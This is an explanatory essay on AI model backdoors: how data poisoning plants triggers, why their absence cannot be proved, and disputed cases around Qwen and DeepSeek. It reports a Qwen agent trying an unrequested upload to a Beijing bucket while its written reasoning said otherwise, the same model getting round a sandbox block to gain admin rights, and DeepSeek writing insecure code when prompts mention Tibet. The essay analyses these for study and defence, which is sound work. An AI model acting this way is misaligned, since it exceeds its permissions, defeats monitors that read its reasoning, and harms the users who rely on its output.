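# Unverified claims of backdoors in AI models: whether they can be disproved, and how to plan for a risk that cannot be tested

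## What it means to claim that an AI model has a backdoor

A backdoor in an AI model is behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in the model and that appears only under a condition that person chose. Otherwise, the model works like any other. Researchers have built thousands of such models, so nobody seriously doubts that backdoors are possible. The disputes are about whether a particular model that companies already use contains one.

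### Weights, training and agents

Today's language models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The weights are the numbers that record those strengths, and they determine what the model does. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set them. Developers first gather and clean an enormous collection of text and other material. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, an algorithm runs the network on this material and adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. Post-training adjusts the weights further, using chosen examples or rewards for good answers. Different companies sometimes carry out different stages. Nobody writes the model's rules by hand, and the finished file typically contains billions of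 numbers with no explanation of what they do.

Some developers publish that file, which makes the model open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights and run them. These developers usually don't release the training data. Other developers keep the weights and sell access to the model over the internet. The news site OODA Loop reported that in August 2026 Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, charged for the use of Qwen3.8-Flash on its own servers while releasing the weights of a related model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

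A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. An AI agent is a model plus software, called scaffolding, that connects it to tools such as a web browser or a command line. When the model outputs a command, the scaffolding runs it and feeds the result back to the model. This repeats until the task is finished. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) identifies this ability to act on connected systems as the important difference between agents and earlier generative models.

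### Backdoor and trigger

Suppose a publisher releases a cooking assistant, and an employee with access to the training data has secretly added a few hundred sample conversations. In each one, the cook mentions a blue kettle and the answer ends with a line praising turnips. After training, the assistant answers a request for lentil soup with an ordinary recipe, but if the cook adds that the blue kettle is on, it gives the same recipe followed by praise for turnips. This learned behavior is the backdoor, and the kettle is its trigger, meaning the input or circumstance that sets it off. Microsoft, writing about its research on detecting backdoors, describes the result as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. The instruction exists only as the combined effect of a great many numbers in the model file, which has no line that reads "if kettle, then turnips".

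TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community, trained language models that answered a question correctly and then, if a trigger phrase was present, moved on to an advert for a fictional product. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that these models also composed new adverts to suit the question, beyond those in the training examples. A backdoor can therefore be a general behaviour as well as a fixed reply. Triggers also vary. In the programme's image-recognition models, they included a coloured polygon, a polygon that worked only in one part of the picture, and a sepia tint over the whole picture. Reese and colleagues also warn that a trigger for a large language model may be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, with no fixed wording to search for.

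A backdoor is also called a "trojan" or "sleeper agent". Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology from the US standards agency NIST, note that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or ordinary users would stumble on it and grow suspicious. "Poisoning" means interfering with training. In data poisoning the attacker controls part of the training data, as the turnip enthusiast did, and in model poisoning the attacker modifies the training process or the weights directly.

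### Other things that people call a backdoor

The word "backdoor" comes from computer security, and people use it loosely. According to Techzine's *A world turned upside down*, Alibaba believes that the American company Anthropic built a backdoor into Claude Code, its application for programmers. That accusation, whether or not it is true, concerns a program on the user's computer. Engineers can take such a program apart and watch what it sends, but this would not show whether the weights of the model behind it contain a backdoor.

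Microsoft notes that an attacker can also hide malware in a model's files so that merely loading the model runs it. This attack does not require changing the weights, and it is an old problem with established remedies, such as malware scanners.

Data collection by a hosted service is a separate issue from a backdoor. When someone types a question into a provider's website, it goes to the provider's computers, and the provider may be able to keep it. This requires no trigger or hidden behaviour, and the remedies are contracts, privacy law or choosing another provider. A company that runs downloaded open weights on its own machines does not send its questions to the developer, so a complaint about Qwen3.8-Flash as a service need not apply to the downloadable Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

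Ordinary security flaws are weaknesses that nobody planted but that an attacker can exploit. For instance, an agent may obey hostile instructions placed in a web page. Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker crafts after training to produce a wrong answer. Reese and colleagues found these hard to tell apart from backdoors by behaviour alone, because in both cases a small patch on the picture changes the label. The difference is that someone plants a backdoor during training, whereas an adversarial example exploits a weakness that an attacker found in the finished model.

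The thing most similar to a backdoor is a training artefact, an unwanted habit that a model picked up in training without anyone intending it. If the publisher's archive happened to include forty years of a turnip growers' newsletter, edited by someone with a blue kettle, the cooking assistant might acquire the same habit without anyone planting it. Reese and colleagues report real cases, which they call "natural trojans". Their simplest example is a network that has learned to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. An outsider can exploit such a shortcut much as if someone had planted it. They also say that consistent errors in a badly trained network can be mistaken for a trojan, and that false alarms of this kind were a problem throughout the programme.

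### Why weights send nothing and agents can

A weights file does nothing until other software reads it. That software turns the user's text into numbers, performs a long series of calculations on them using the weights, and converts the result into text. None of these calculations opens a network connection. Jason Martin, a researcher at the security company HiddenLayer, says in Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* that a model running on a company's own premises will not send data to China on its own. HiddenLayer had examined DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, and found no evidence of country-specific backdoors.

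Martin is right about the weights, but he was talking about an installed model, and many people now install agents. If an agent's scaffolding executes whatever command the model produces, the model can upload a file by writing the command to do so. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports such an attempt in a test by the Canadian company Cohere, which blocked it and could not tell whether it was deliberate or a leftover from training. Even with an agent, the surrounding system makes the connection, and the people who run that system can restrict it.

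A model without tools can still do damage through the people who rely on its output, for example when a programmer copies insecure code into a product. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) makes this a central worry, because a compromised model only has to influence decisions in ways that are hard to notice.

### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who says "this model has a backdoor" is normally claiming that the behaviour occurs, that a specific condition triggers it, that somebody put it there, and that this person meant harm. There can be excellent evidence for one of these claims and none for the next.

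A good record is enough to show that the behaviour occurs. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A useful record therefore includes the exact version of the weights, the whole input, the settings and the number of attempts. A screenshot of the output alone is weak evidence, because the user might have asked for that behaviour earlier in the conversation.

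To show that a condition sets off the behaviour, an investigator has to give the model the same requests many times with the kettle and many times without it, then compare the answers. If turnips appear in two answers out of a thousand either way, the kettle is irrelevant, however striking those two answers are. An inexact version of the condition may also work. Microsoft found that parts of a trigger phrase often activate a backdoor, and that in some models a single fragment is enough. An investigator who has found a phrase that works may therefore not have found the one the attacker chose.

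Most of the useful evidence about whether somebody planted a backdoor is outside the model, in training data, records of who changed what, or the testimony of people involved. The weights can help a little, because a reliable response to a long nonsense string that appears in no ordinary text would be hard to explain as an accident. But even proof that a backdoor was planted would not show who did it, and the developer is only one suspect. Semgrep, a software-security company, cites research by Anthropic in which the number of poisoned samples needed for a backdoor was small and did not rise with the size of the model, so a stranger who can get text into the training data may be able to plant one. Someone else could download a clean model, retrain it and offer the altered copy under a familiar name. Semgrep also cites a 1984 lecture in which the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a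 compiler, the program that turns a programmer's source code into runnable software, that secretly inserted a backdoor into everything it compiled, including later versions of itself. Programmers who used it would have shipped backdoors without knowing it, and a developer who builds on somebody else's model or data could do the same.

A backdoor does not by itself show harmful intent, though people often assume it does. The TrojAI teams built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans, solely to test detection methods. Developers sometimes insert a secret trigger as a fingerprint to help them recognise copies of their model, and Microsoft says its scanner may miss such triggers. Other cases are less clear. Semgrep observes that developers routinely train models to refuse certain requests, which one user may call alignment and another poisoning. Evidence about intent has to come from what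 the behaviour accomplishes, who gains by it, and whether the developer disclosed it.

The technical literature is inconsistent on this last point. Vassilev and colleagues include malice in their definition of a trojan, while Reese and colleagues use a working definition for their tests that includes only a specific behaviour in response to a specific trigger. It seems better to treat harm as a separate claim, because otherwise anyone who shows that a trigger was planted has also shown malice by definition, without any evidence of motive.

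### Three meanings of "cannot be disproved"

A claim is unfalsifiable if no possible observation would contradict it. Most backdoor claims are falsifiable, though people are tempted to say that none are. The claim in the turnip case can be stated in three ways.

The claim "Mentioning a blue kettle makes this model praise turnips" is easy to check. Until somebody does, the fact that nobody has disproved it shows only that nobody has tested it.

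The claim "Some phrase or other makes this model praise turnips" is much harder to disprove, but it can be disproved in principle. The weights are fixed and the length of the input is limited, so there is a definite answer to how the model would respond to each possible input. (Even a trigger such as a date has to reach the model as part of its input.) A complete understanding of the weights would reveal whether the phrase exists, but nobody can come close to that for a large model. Semgrep contrasts models with conventional programs, which specialists can reverse-engineer into a full description of what they do. That is a little generous, since flaws in conventional programs can go unnoticed for years. Reese and colleagues accept that any detection method may miss a trojan. Microsoft's scanner works best on backdoors that produce one fixed response, and it needs the weights, so outsiders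 cannot use it on a model that they can reach only through a hosted service. What is "impossible with present means" therefore depends on the year and on who is checking, since a developer with the training data can check things that a customer cannot.

Someone might claim that a model praises turnips when it receives some signal, and that clean test results show how well the signal is hidden. This claim is unfalsifiable in the strict sense, because the accuser has arranged for every result to count in its favour. A claim is also unfalsifiable if the accuser will not say what behaviour would count as the backdoor. Better detection cannot help with either kind of claim.

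Reassuring statements can be as ambiguous as accusations, so it helps to ask which of these meanings the speaker has in mind. Semgrep wrote in July 2026 that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models. That statement covers both models that people have searched with imperfect tools and models that hardly anyone has searched.

People deciding whether to use a model look for assurance, which is grounded confidence, short of proof, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Microsoft describes assurance as several overlapping safeguards, with no guarantee that they remove every risk. Whether the confidence is well grounded depends on the threat model, a written statement of what an organisation wants to protect, who might attack it, what abilities those attackers have, and which risks the organisation accepts. TrojAI assumed a buyer who has a model built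 by an outside party and must check the finished product. A company that trains its own model on text from the web would need to describe a different adversary, someone who has no access to its computers but can publish a web page.

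## Two disputed reports: Qwen's upload attempt and DeepSeek's insecure code

Cohere published its report on the Qwen model's attempted upload to Beijing on 26 October 2026. Eleven months earlier, the American security company CrowdStrike had reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Both reports raise the suspicion of a backdoor, but neither company said that anyone had planted the behaviour it found.

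### What happened in Cohere's sandbox

Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* tries to refute a belief that the company attributes to many businesses and government contractors, that data cannot leave the building if the model runs on their own servers. Many people now depend on that belief. Cohere cites a figure from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, where Chinese models made up 41% of downloads in the year before March 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, says the model in question has been downloaded more than three million times since its release on 24 August.

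Cohere was running Qwen3.8-Flash-Next through CTI-REALM, a set of Microsoft test tasks in which an AI agent does the work of a security analyst. Attackers often use curl, a common file-transfer tool, to download a script into a computer's temporary folder and then run it. The model's task, a routine defensive one, was to write a rule that would detect this. It had a command line inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where software can misbehave without affecting anything important.

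Instead of writing the rule, the model did four things in a single turn, according to Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026), which goes through the published record line by line. It listed the temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had, and read the machine's settings for looking up internet addresses. Then it issued a command to upload a short test string to a storage bucket (a named storage area at a cloud provider) on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing and display the response code, which would have shown whether the upload worked. Cohere's sandbox had no route to the internet, so the request failed.

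The string was fixed text labelled as a probe. Franzen (2026) points out in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that the upload did not include the folder listing or network settings the model had just looked at. The popular story that Qwen leaks its users' data to China is therefore wrong both about what the model tried to send and about whether anything arrived.

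Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is a reasoning model, so it writes out its reasoning before it acts. In this run it concluded that a brief acknowledgement would do, with no tool calls, and then immediately made the tool calls. Its reasoning also referred to an earlier exchange with the user that had never taken place. Le Recul reports that Cohere sees such invented exchanges in about 1% of Qwen3.8's first responses and could not connect them to the upload. If they do contribute, something else must too, because they are at least a thousand times as common as the upload.

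Whatever its cause, the mismatch between reasoning and action matters to teams that supervise agents by reading their reasoning and stepping in when it mentions something dangerous. Cohere argues convincingly that any such safeguard would have let the upload through. The mismatch is weaker as evidence of concealment. Le Recul notes that Anthropic showed in April 2025 that reasoning models often leave out what actually guides their answers, so the gap isn't peculiar to this model.

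Cohere says the behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls across all its evaluations, which is not the rate for this particular task. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model produced a correct detection rule. Cohere also calculates that a service handling ten million agent turns a week could produce up to 100 such calls. That number is an upper limit, and it assumes that customers' work triggers the behaviour as often as Cohere's tests did.

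### Prefilled completions

Waiting for something that happens less than once in 100,000 calls is slow and expensive, so Cohere used a shortcut called prefilling. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it calculates the probabilities for each token from all the text so far, regardless of who wrote it. An investigator can therefore write the beginning of an answer and have the model continue it as if the model had written that beginning itself.

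Cohere gave the model the start of its own recorded run and an unfinished command, and collected hundreds of continuations at each step. In 23% to 36% of them, the model directed a request to the internal address where servers at Amazon, Google and Microsoft fetch their temporary access keys. Cohere interprets this as an attempt to grab credentials, although Constantin reports that the sandbox had none.

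Next, Cohere added the option that tells the transfer tool to save a download to disk. The share of continuations containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%. The share containing a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%, most often a file proxy belonging to Alibaba. (A host is the part of an address that names the server.)

These numbers are less dramatic than they look. A command that specifies where to save a download needs an address to download from, and any model that has learned how the tool works will supply one, so the rise to 92% is close to trivial. It also explains most of the 46-fold increase in watchlisted hosts, because addresses of every kind increased 23-fold while the watchlisted share only doubled, from about one in eight (0.5 out of 4) to one in four (23 out of 92). Even the doubling is uncertain, because 0.5% of a few hundred continuations is a handful at most.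 Without the same figures for another model, nobody can tell whether one in four is high.

The cooking assistant from the blue-kettle example shows the general limitation. Suppose someone suspects that a clean version of it mentions turnips unusually often. They start its reply with "The best root vegetable for this soup is the", let it finish the sentence a few hundred times, and get turnips in 30% of cases. They have learned which root vegetable the assistant tends to name when it has to name one, but not how often it brings up root vegetables when somebody asks for lentil soup.

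Prefilling is still a reasonable way to explore. It can show that a model is capable of producing a particular text, and it lets an investigator compare several models from the same starting point. But when the investigator supplies the beginning of the response, the resulting percentage can't be taken as the rate in ordinary use.

### Check Point's replays

Three days after Cohere's report, the Israeli security company Check Point used prefilling to examine the upload's destination. Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) describes 64 replays of the incident. Wes (2026) explains in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that each replay started from the recorded command, cut off after the test string and before the destination, so the model had to fill in where to send the string. The model produced 52 distinct hosts, including some that looked like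 machines on a local network and some that were not valid addresses.

The 64 replays produced 52 different hosts, so the most common one appeared at most 13 times, or in about one replay in five. If somebody had trained the model to send files to one server, that server should have appeared in most of the replays. The replays also continued from the recorded text, so a trigger hidden in that text should still have been active. This is decent evidence against a fixed destination in this context.

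However, the count is of host names, and every bucket at a cloud provider has its own. A model that always chose Alibaba Cloud but varied the bucket would therefore produce as many distinct hosts as one that chose companies at random. Cornelißen, writing two days before Check Point, describes a batch of 64 generated addresses that included hosts at Amazon and Microsoft as well as placeholders, which suggests real variety. Cornelißen also reports that an Alibaba Cloud host was the most frequent destination the model generated in Cohere's tests, which is roughly what you would expect from a model that Alibaba had trained on its own infrastructure.

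Check Point also ran an experiment that started from an earlier point, where the model was checking which transfer tools were available. Swapping the order of two tools in that check changed how often the model went on to write a network command. The result depended on a seemingly irrelevant detail, which is a good reason to distrust any single percentage from a prefilled start.

However many replays Check Point had run, they could not have shown how often the model begins an upload that nobody asked for. The probability that a fresh run ends in an upload to a given server is a product of two numbers:

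*P(upload to the server) = P(the run begins an upload) × P(it goes to that server, once begun)*

A replay that starts inside the command estimates only the second factor. The first is 1 by construction, because the investigators supplied the beginning themselves. Say that the second factor is one in five. If one fresh run in ten began an upload, one run in fifty would send something to that server. If one run in a million did, it would be one in five million. Check Point's 64 replays would look exactly the same in both worlds. (Strictly, they estimate the second factor for one recorded beginning, and the model might choose other destinations after a different one.)

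Check Point acknowledges that its experiments begin after the model has entered a tool call. Wes sensibly concludes that the first question to ask about such a test is where it starts. Measuring how often the model begins an upload would require giving it the task many times, with none of the answer supplied, and counting the uploads it starts. At the rates Cohere reports, this would take hundreds of thousands of runs, and nobody seems to have published such a count. Cohere's overall figure comes closest because it describes runs without prefilling, but it combines many tasks.

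### The objections, and Cohere's replies

Critics on X responded to Cohere within hours, and several thought the model had been doing its job. A person who writes detection rules may first run a harmless version of the attack to see what it looks like in the logs, and one user who writes such rules for a living called the incident a "nothingburger". Franzen, who collected these reactions, is unconvinced, because the task concerned a download followed by execution and the model attempted an upload. The model's reasoning doesn't support the critics' explanation either, since it contains a decision to do nothing and no plan to test a rule. But that reasoning was wrong about the tool calls, so it is poor evidence.

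A better explanation is that the upload was a training artefact. Adam Karvonen, a researcher at Truthful AI, guessed this and called the report overblown. Developers train agents in sandboxes, and Cornelißen suggests that if Alibaba's sandboxes used its own cloud, the model may have learned to put files into buckets there and may occasionally do so where it makes no sense. Eugene Cheah, an AI developer, asked whether people would be equally suspicious if a future Cohere model produced code that pointed to Cohere's training environment. Others made the same point about an American model and Amazon's storage service.

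This explanation accounts for the Alibaba address, the meaningless test string and the varied destinations in the replays. Cohere accepts that it is possible, but nobody outside Alibaba can confirm it. Alibaba could search its training data and the logs of its training environments for the bucket's name, and finding it there would be strong evidence for this explanation.

According to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026), Alibaba was not immediately available for comment when contacted outside its regular business hours. VentureBeat and The Register also requested comment and got no reply. Alibaba does not seem to have followed up with a public explanation in November.

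Another objection is that the bucket may never have existed. Franzen's outlet, VentureBeat, sent a harmless request to the address and was told that there was no such bucket. An attacker who wanted to collect stolen files would presumably have created one, so this counts against a working collection point. Franzen says this isn't conclusive, because the bucket might have existed when Cohere ran its test, and Cohere has not established who, if anyone, controlled it. Le Recul adds that somebody else could claim an unused bucket name. The model's accidental habit would then leak files to someone who had nothing to do with training it.

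People also complained about how little Cohere had published. It released the record of one run, the exact tokens and a script for reproducing its follow-up tests. The record stops before the result of the upload command, so outsiders have to take Cohere's word that the connection was blocked. That gap matters less than critics suggested, because the dispute is about what the model attempted, and the record includes the attempt. Anyone with the weights can use the exact tokens to calculate the probability the model assigns to each one. An invented record would probably contain steps to which the model assigns a very low probability.

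Some critics suspected that Cohere had produced the behaviour by feeding the model half a network command. Cohere replied that the original attempt arose in a normal run, and that it used this technique, called prefilling, only afterwards to look for a cause. The upload attempt was spontaneous as far as anyone can tell, but the critics are right that prefilling influenced the percentages from the follow-up tests.

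The most damaging objection is that Cohere published no equivalent results for Meta's Llama, OpenAI's open-weight models, DeepSeek, Kimi or its own models. Agents do odd things at low rates, and every one of these models might attempt a pointless upload once in a few hundred thousand calls, each to the cloud provider most familiar from its training. Another of Cohere's findings hints that the model also misbehaves in ways that have nothing to do with Beijing. In a separate offline test, it tried to create a disk in memory without the administrator rights this requires. When the sandbox blocked this, the model used a Linux feature to obtain those rights inside a compartment of its own.

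Cohere also has something to gain. It sells models to businesses and governments, competes with Alibaba for customers, and used the same post to call for government rules on where models come from. That is a reason to want the tests Cohere left out, though it doesn't make the record false. Running those tests on Cohere's own models would have been a good start.

Cohere has been more careful about intent than many of its readers. Ivan Zhang, one of its founders, told The Register that the company had no evidence to justify calling the upload deliberate and did not claim that it was. Another founder, Nick Frosst, made the broader claim that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". This is true because he said "may", but the published evidence for it is one run of one model.

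Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, has carried out the only separate investigation. According to Le Recul, it found no evidence that Qwen models maliciously "phone home" to China or try to extract sensitive data. It did find related behaviour, including in Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model that people can run on a good personal computer. The second finding makes it less likely that Cohere's run was a pure fluke, but it doesn't help much to identify the cause, since sibling models may share an accident of training as easily as something an insider planted.

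### How far the Qwen evidence goes

The evidence supports the first of the four claims that make up a backdoor allegation: the model attempted an upload that nobody had asked for. One run is enough to show that this can happen, and the exact tokens were released, so the record is unusually easy to check.

The second claim, that a specific condition triggers the behaviour, has almost no support. The same prompt gave a normal answer on the next attempt, so the prompt alone is not a reliable trigger, and Cohere has not identified anything else that is. The model does produce more network addresses when given half a command, but that reflects how it completes commands, and no attacker could count on a victim to type the first half.

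There is no direct evidence for the third claim, that somebody put the behaviour there. The Beijing address doesn't suggest it, because an accident of training at Alibaba would point to the same place. The upload is also poor evidence of harmful intent, since it contains no data and goes to a bucket that may never have existed. Wes concludes that the evidence supports "an unsafe action attempt, not a proven backdoor", and would withhold broad authority from the model in the meantime, which seems about right.

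### DeepSeek-R1 and the politically sensitive prompt

CrowdStrike's study is a year older, and its methods are more satisfying. The story first came out in September 2025, when the OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) recorded it as an AI incident. According to that record, DeepSeek wrote worse code or refused requests outright depending on the intended user's political or regional identity. CrowdStrike's fuller account, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), appeared on 20 November.

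Uren (2025) explains in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* that the researchers first gave DeepSeek-R1 and other leading models straightforward coding requests to find out how often each wrote insecure code under ordinary conditions. They then added a detail about who the code was for, which had no bearing on how to write the program. They put this detail in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request.

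Cyber Daily reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt contained no such detail, against 16% for a Western competitor. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%, a relative increase of more than 40%. Stefan Stein of CrowdStrike wrote that added details made the quality of the code vary greatly, especially details the Party would probably consider sensitive. His wording implies that other details also had some effect.

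CrowdStrike also shows two answers to the same request for code to process PayPal payments. The model wrote a secure, ready-to-use program when the request did not mention the customer. When the request said that the customer was a financial institution in Tibet, the model wrote secret values directly into the code, handled users' data insecurely, and produced a program that was not even valid code. Its answer still described the program as following PayPal's best practices.

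The pair proves little by itself, so the case rests on how often the model writes vulnerable code with and without the mention of Tibet. If the model wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time whether or not the prompt mentioned Tibet, someone who requested one answer of each kind would get a clean one without Tibet and a flawed one with it about 15% of the time (0.81 × 0.19).

CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* quotes the researchers' alternative explanation. Chinese regulations require AI systems to avoid politically sensitive content, so DeepSeek may have added training steps to keep the model in line with the Party's values. The model may then have formed an unintended association with terms such as "Falun Gong" and "Uyghur", which may interfere with its work even on programming tasks. The researchers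 suggest that this could be an instance of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow makes it behave badly in areas the training didn't cover.

This is a hypothesis, and confirming it would require DeepSeek's training records or a careful experiment on a similar model. The obvious alternative is sabotage, since someone who wanted to weaken the computer systems of groups that Beijing dislikes would want much the pattern that CrowdStrike found. But a saboteur would want a more effective method. Code that does not run never goes into service, a refusal warns the user that something is wrong, and nearly three-quarters of the Tibetan programs were unaffected. The pattern therefore fits an accident better, though it doesn't rule out an incompetent saboteur.

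The evidence here supports the first two claims, that the behaviour occurs and that it depends on a condition the researchers could add and remove while keeping the coding task the same. CrowdStrike could establish this because the behaviour is common enough for a difference between 19% and 27% to show up in a manageable number of runs, whereas Cohere was investigating behaviour thousands of times rarer.

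The third claim has two parts. If the researchers are right, somebody deliberately trained the model to follow the Party's line on Tibet, but nobody chose the insecure code that resulted. The insecure code would then be a training artefact, though DeepSeek would still be responsible for the training that caused it. The study offers no evidence of an intent to harm, and the researchers' explanation doesn't depend on one. A programmer in Lhasa who deploys the code has the same vulnerability whether or not anyone intended it.

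## Why testing cannot show that a backdoor is absent

To claim that a model has a backdoor is to claim that at least one possible input sets off hidden behaviour. A single working trigger proves the claim, but to refute it, someone would have to check every possible input and find no trigger.

### Unicorns and element 72

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a claim is scientific only if some observation could contradict it. No observation could contradict a claim that only says something exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of unicorns, where failing to see one in a particular place doesn't show that there are none elsewhere. One observation can refute a universal claim, as a black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of white swans proves that claim. "This model has no backdoor" is a universal claim about inputs, so testers can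 refute it but can't prove it by accumulating good results.

Popper was thinking of claims with no limits in space or time, but a model accepts a limited amount of text, so a backdoor claim can in principle be refuted by testing every possible input. In practice, there are far too many inputs to test. NVIDIA gives the limit for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as 262,144 tokens without special extensions. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (a round number, for illustration), the number of full-length inputs has more than 1.3 million digits. Even for inputs of twenty tokens, about one sentence, there are 10^100 possibilities, compared with around 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

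Scientists do make successful claims about things nobody has yet seen, and Popper used hafnium, the element with atomic number 72, to explain how. All attempts to find it failed until the physicist Niels Bohr used his theory to predict several of its properties. Chemists then knew what to look for, and failing to find it would have counted against the theory.

Someone who suspects a backdoor can make the claim testable by naming a trigger, a behaviour and a rate. For example, the claim "When a request mentions a blue kettle, this version praises turnips in at least half of its answers" takes an afternoon to test. If twenty requests with the kettle produce no turnips, that is strong evidence against the claim, because a true rate of one half would give that result less than once in a million attempts. People tend to leave out the rate, and without it the accuser can always say that the twenty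 runs were unlucky. CrowdStrike's claim about DeepSeek-R1 and Tibet has all three parts, so anyone with the weights could repeat the test and get a result that contradicts the claim.

After a test finds no backdoor, the accuser may say that the kettle has to be enamel. That's a fair amendment, because a trigger may be more specific than anyone suspected, and the new claim can be tested too. It stops being fair when the accuser keeps amending the claim without end, or changes what a word in it means to fit every result. The computer-security researchers Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, give the old example of the claim that no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge, which is defended by saying that any Scotsman who does so is not a true one.

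### Herley's asymmetry

The same asymmetry affects computer security in general. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that observing a failure can show that a system is insecure, but no amount of observation can show that it is secure. Suppose someone claims that a six-character password will be guessed one day. A successful guess would prove the claim, but Herley's fifteen years of using six lower-case letters at a large online retailer without incident do not refute it, because the password could still be guessed later.

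To claim that a precaution is necessary is to claim that every system without it is insecure. Only a secure system that lacks the precaution could refute this, and nobody can identify a secure system. The same argument applies to any precaution, so nobody can refute the claim that a server must be painted green to be secure, any more than they can refute the claim that it needs a password.

A claim that a precaution is enough to keep attackers out, by contrast, can be disproved by one successful attack on a protected system. After such an attack, the defenders add something. After a quiet year, they can't tell whether a given precaution stopped the attacks or whether there was nothing to stop, so they keep it. The list of precautions can therefore only grow. Herley calls this a ratchet, and complains that it leaves defenders unable to identify waste or to say which precautions matter most.

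It can also lead to demands that nobody could meet. A separate password for every account is enough to stop a break-in at one site from spreading to the others. If people treat this as necessary, a user with a hundred accounts and 40 random bits in each password has to memorise 4,525 bits, of which 4,000 are the passwords and the rest is which password goes with which account. Herley equates this to learning the first 1,362 decimal places of π.

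The publisher of the cooking assistant could run into the same problem. After hearing the rumour about the blue kettle, it deletes kettles from every request. A year passes without turnips, but that would happen whether the filter worked or there had never been a backdoor. Then someone points out that a saucepan might also work as a trigger, so the publisher extends the filter to all cookware and eventually to vegetables. It has a reason for each addition but never treats a quiet month as a reason to remove one, so the filter grows until the assistant can no longer help with basic dishes such as soup.

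Herley also points out that if defenders wrongly assume an attacker can't do something, a successful attack will show them their mistake, but if they wrongly assume an attacker can do it, nothing ever will. So if they are wrong to assume that a developer can hide a perfectly concealed trigger, nobody would discover the mistake.

Part of Herley's argument applies less well to models than it seems to, because it depends on the future being unknown, and a model's weights are a file that doesn't change. Testers can't rule out a backdoor in a model because it has too many possible inputs to try, but the people who deploy it have some control over that number. Suppose a company uses a model only to process a form with three menus of a hundred options each, which allows a million possible inputs. If the company also sets the model to choose the most probable token every time, so that the same input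 always gets the same answer, it can try them all and prove that no input from the form triggers a backdoor. Almost nobody deploys a language model this way, because the attraction is that people can type what they like.

### Whether the ratchet really turns only one way

The security writer Bruce Schneier liked the paper but thought its conclusion too strong. Schneier on Security's *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) calls the argument "both true and not true", because people can still estimate what different precautions cost and achieve, though this is more of an art than a science. A reader added that people do drop precautions that are no longer worth the money. For example, software companies used to rush out fixes for flaws that self-spreading worms could exploit, but returned to releasing them on the ordinary schedule once such worms became rare.

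Herley replied that such comparisons are possible and that people should make more of them. But if people accept the argument that a sufficiently motivated attacker makes the precaution necessary anyway, no evidence of poor results can count against it.

This seems right, and it makes the ratchet less alarming. Evidence can't refute the claim that a precaution is necessary, but it can discredit the reason people had for believing it. Herley and van Oorschot give the example of organisations that force users to change their passwords regularly. Many do this on the assumption that a stolen old password will then be useless, but an experiment found that many of the new passwords were easy to guess from the old ones. Somebody could still insist that regular changes are necessary for security, but they would need a new reason.

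### Stating what would count against the claim

Herley and van Oorschot recommend several habits for avoiding this trap, most of which amount to making claims that could be shown to be wrong. They say that people who recommend a precaution should justify it with evidence of better outcomes, even if it is called a "best practice". Those people should also write down their assumptions, separate what follows by logic from what somebody has observed, and try harder to refute their beliefs than to confirm them. In a 2017 IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, Herley advises managers to try to describe the evidence that would convince them they're wrong.

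The history of passwords shows what happens otherwise. In 1978 two researchers recommended mixing digits and special characters into passwords, expecting users to then choose something close to random. They also recommended storing passwords only in scrambled form, which was good advice but made it hard to see what users chose. Only about three decades later did studies show that the rule about mixing characters didn't have the expected effect.

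A precaution may also be worth having even if it makes no visible difference most of the time. Lifeboats, for example, help passengers only if the ship sinks. Herley proposes stating the conditions under which the precaution should matter, then looking at outcomes under those conditions. For the kettle filter, the publisher would train a copy of the assistant to have the backdoor, send it requests that mention kettles, and compare its answers with the filter on and off. If turnips appear in the answers equally often, the filter is useless. This experiment tests the filter, which the publisher can change, but it won't reveal whether the original assistant has a backdoor.

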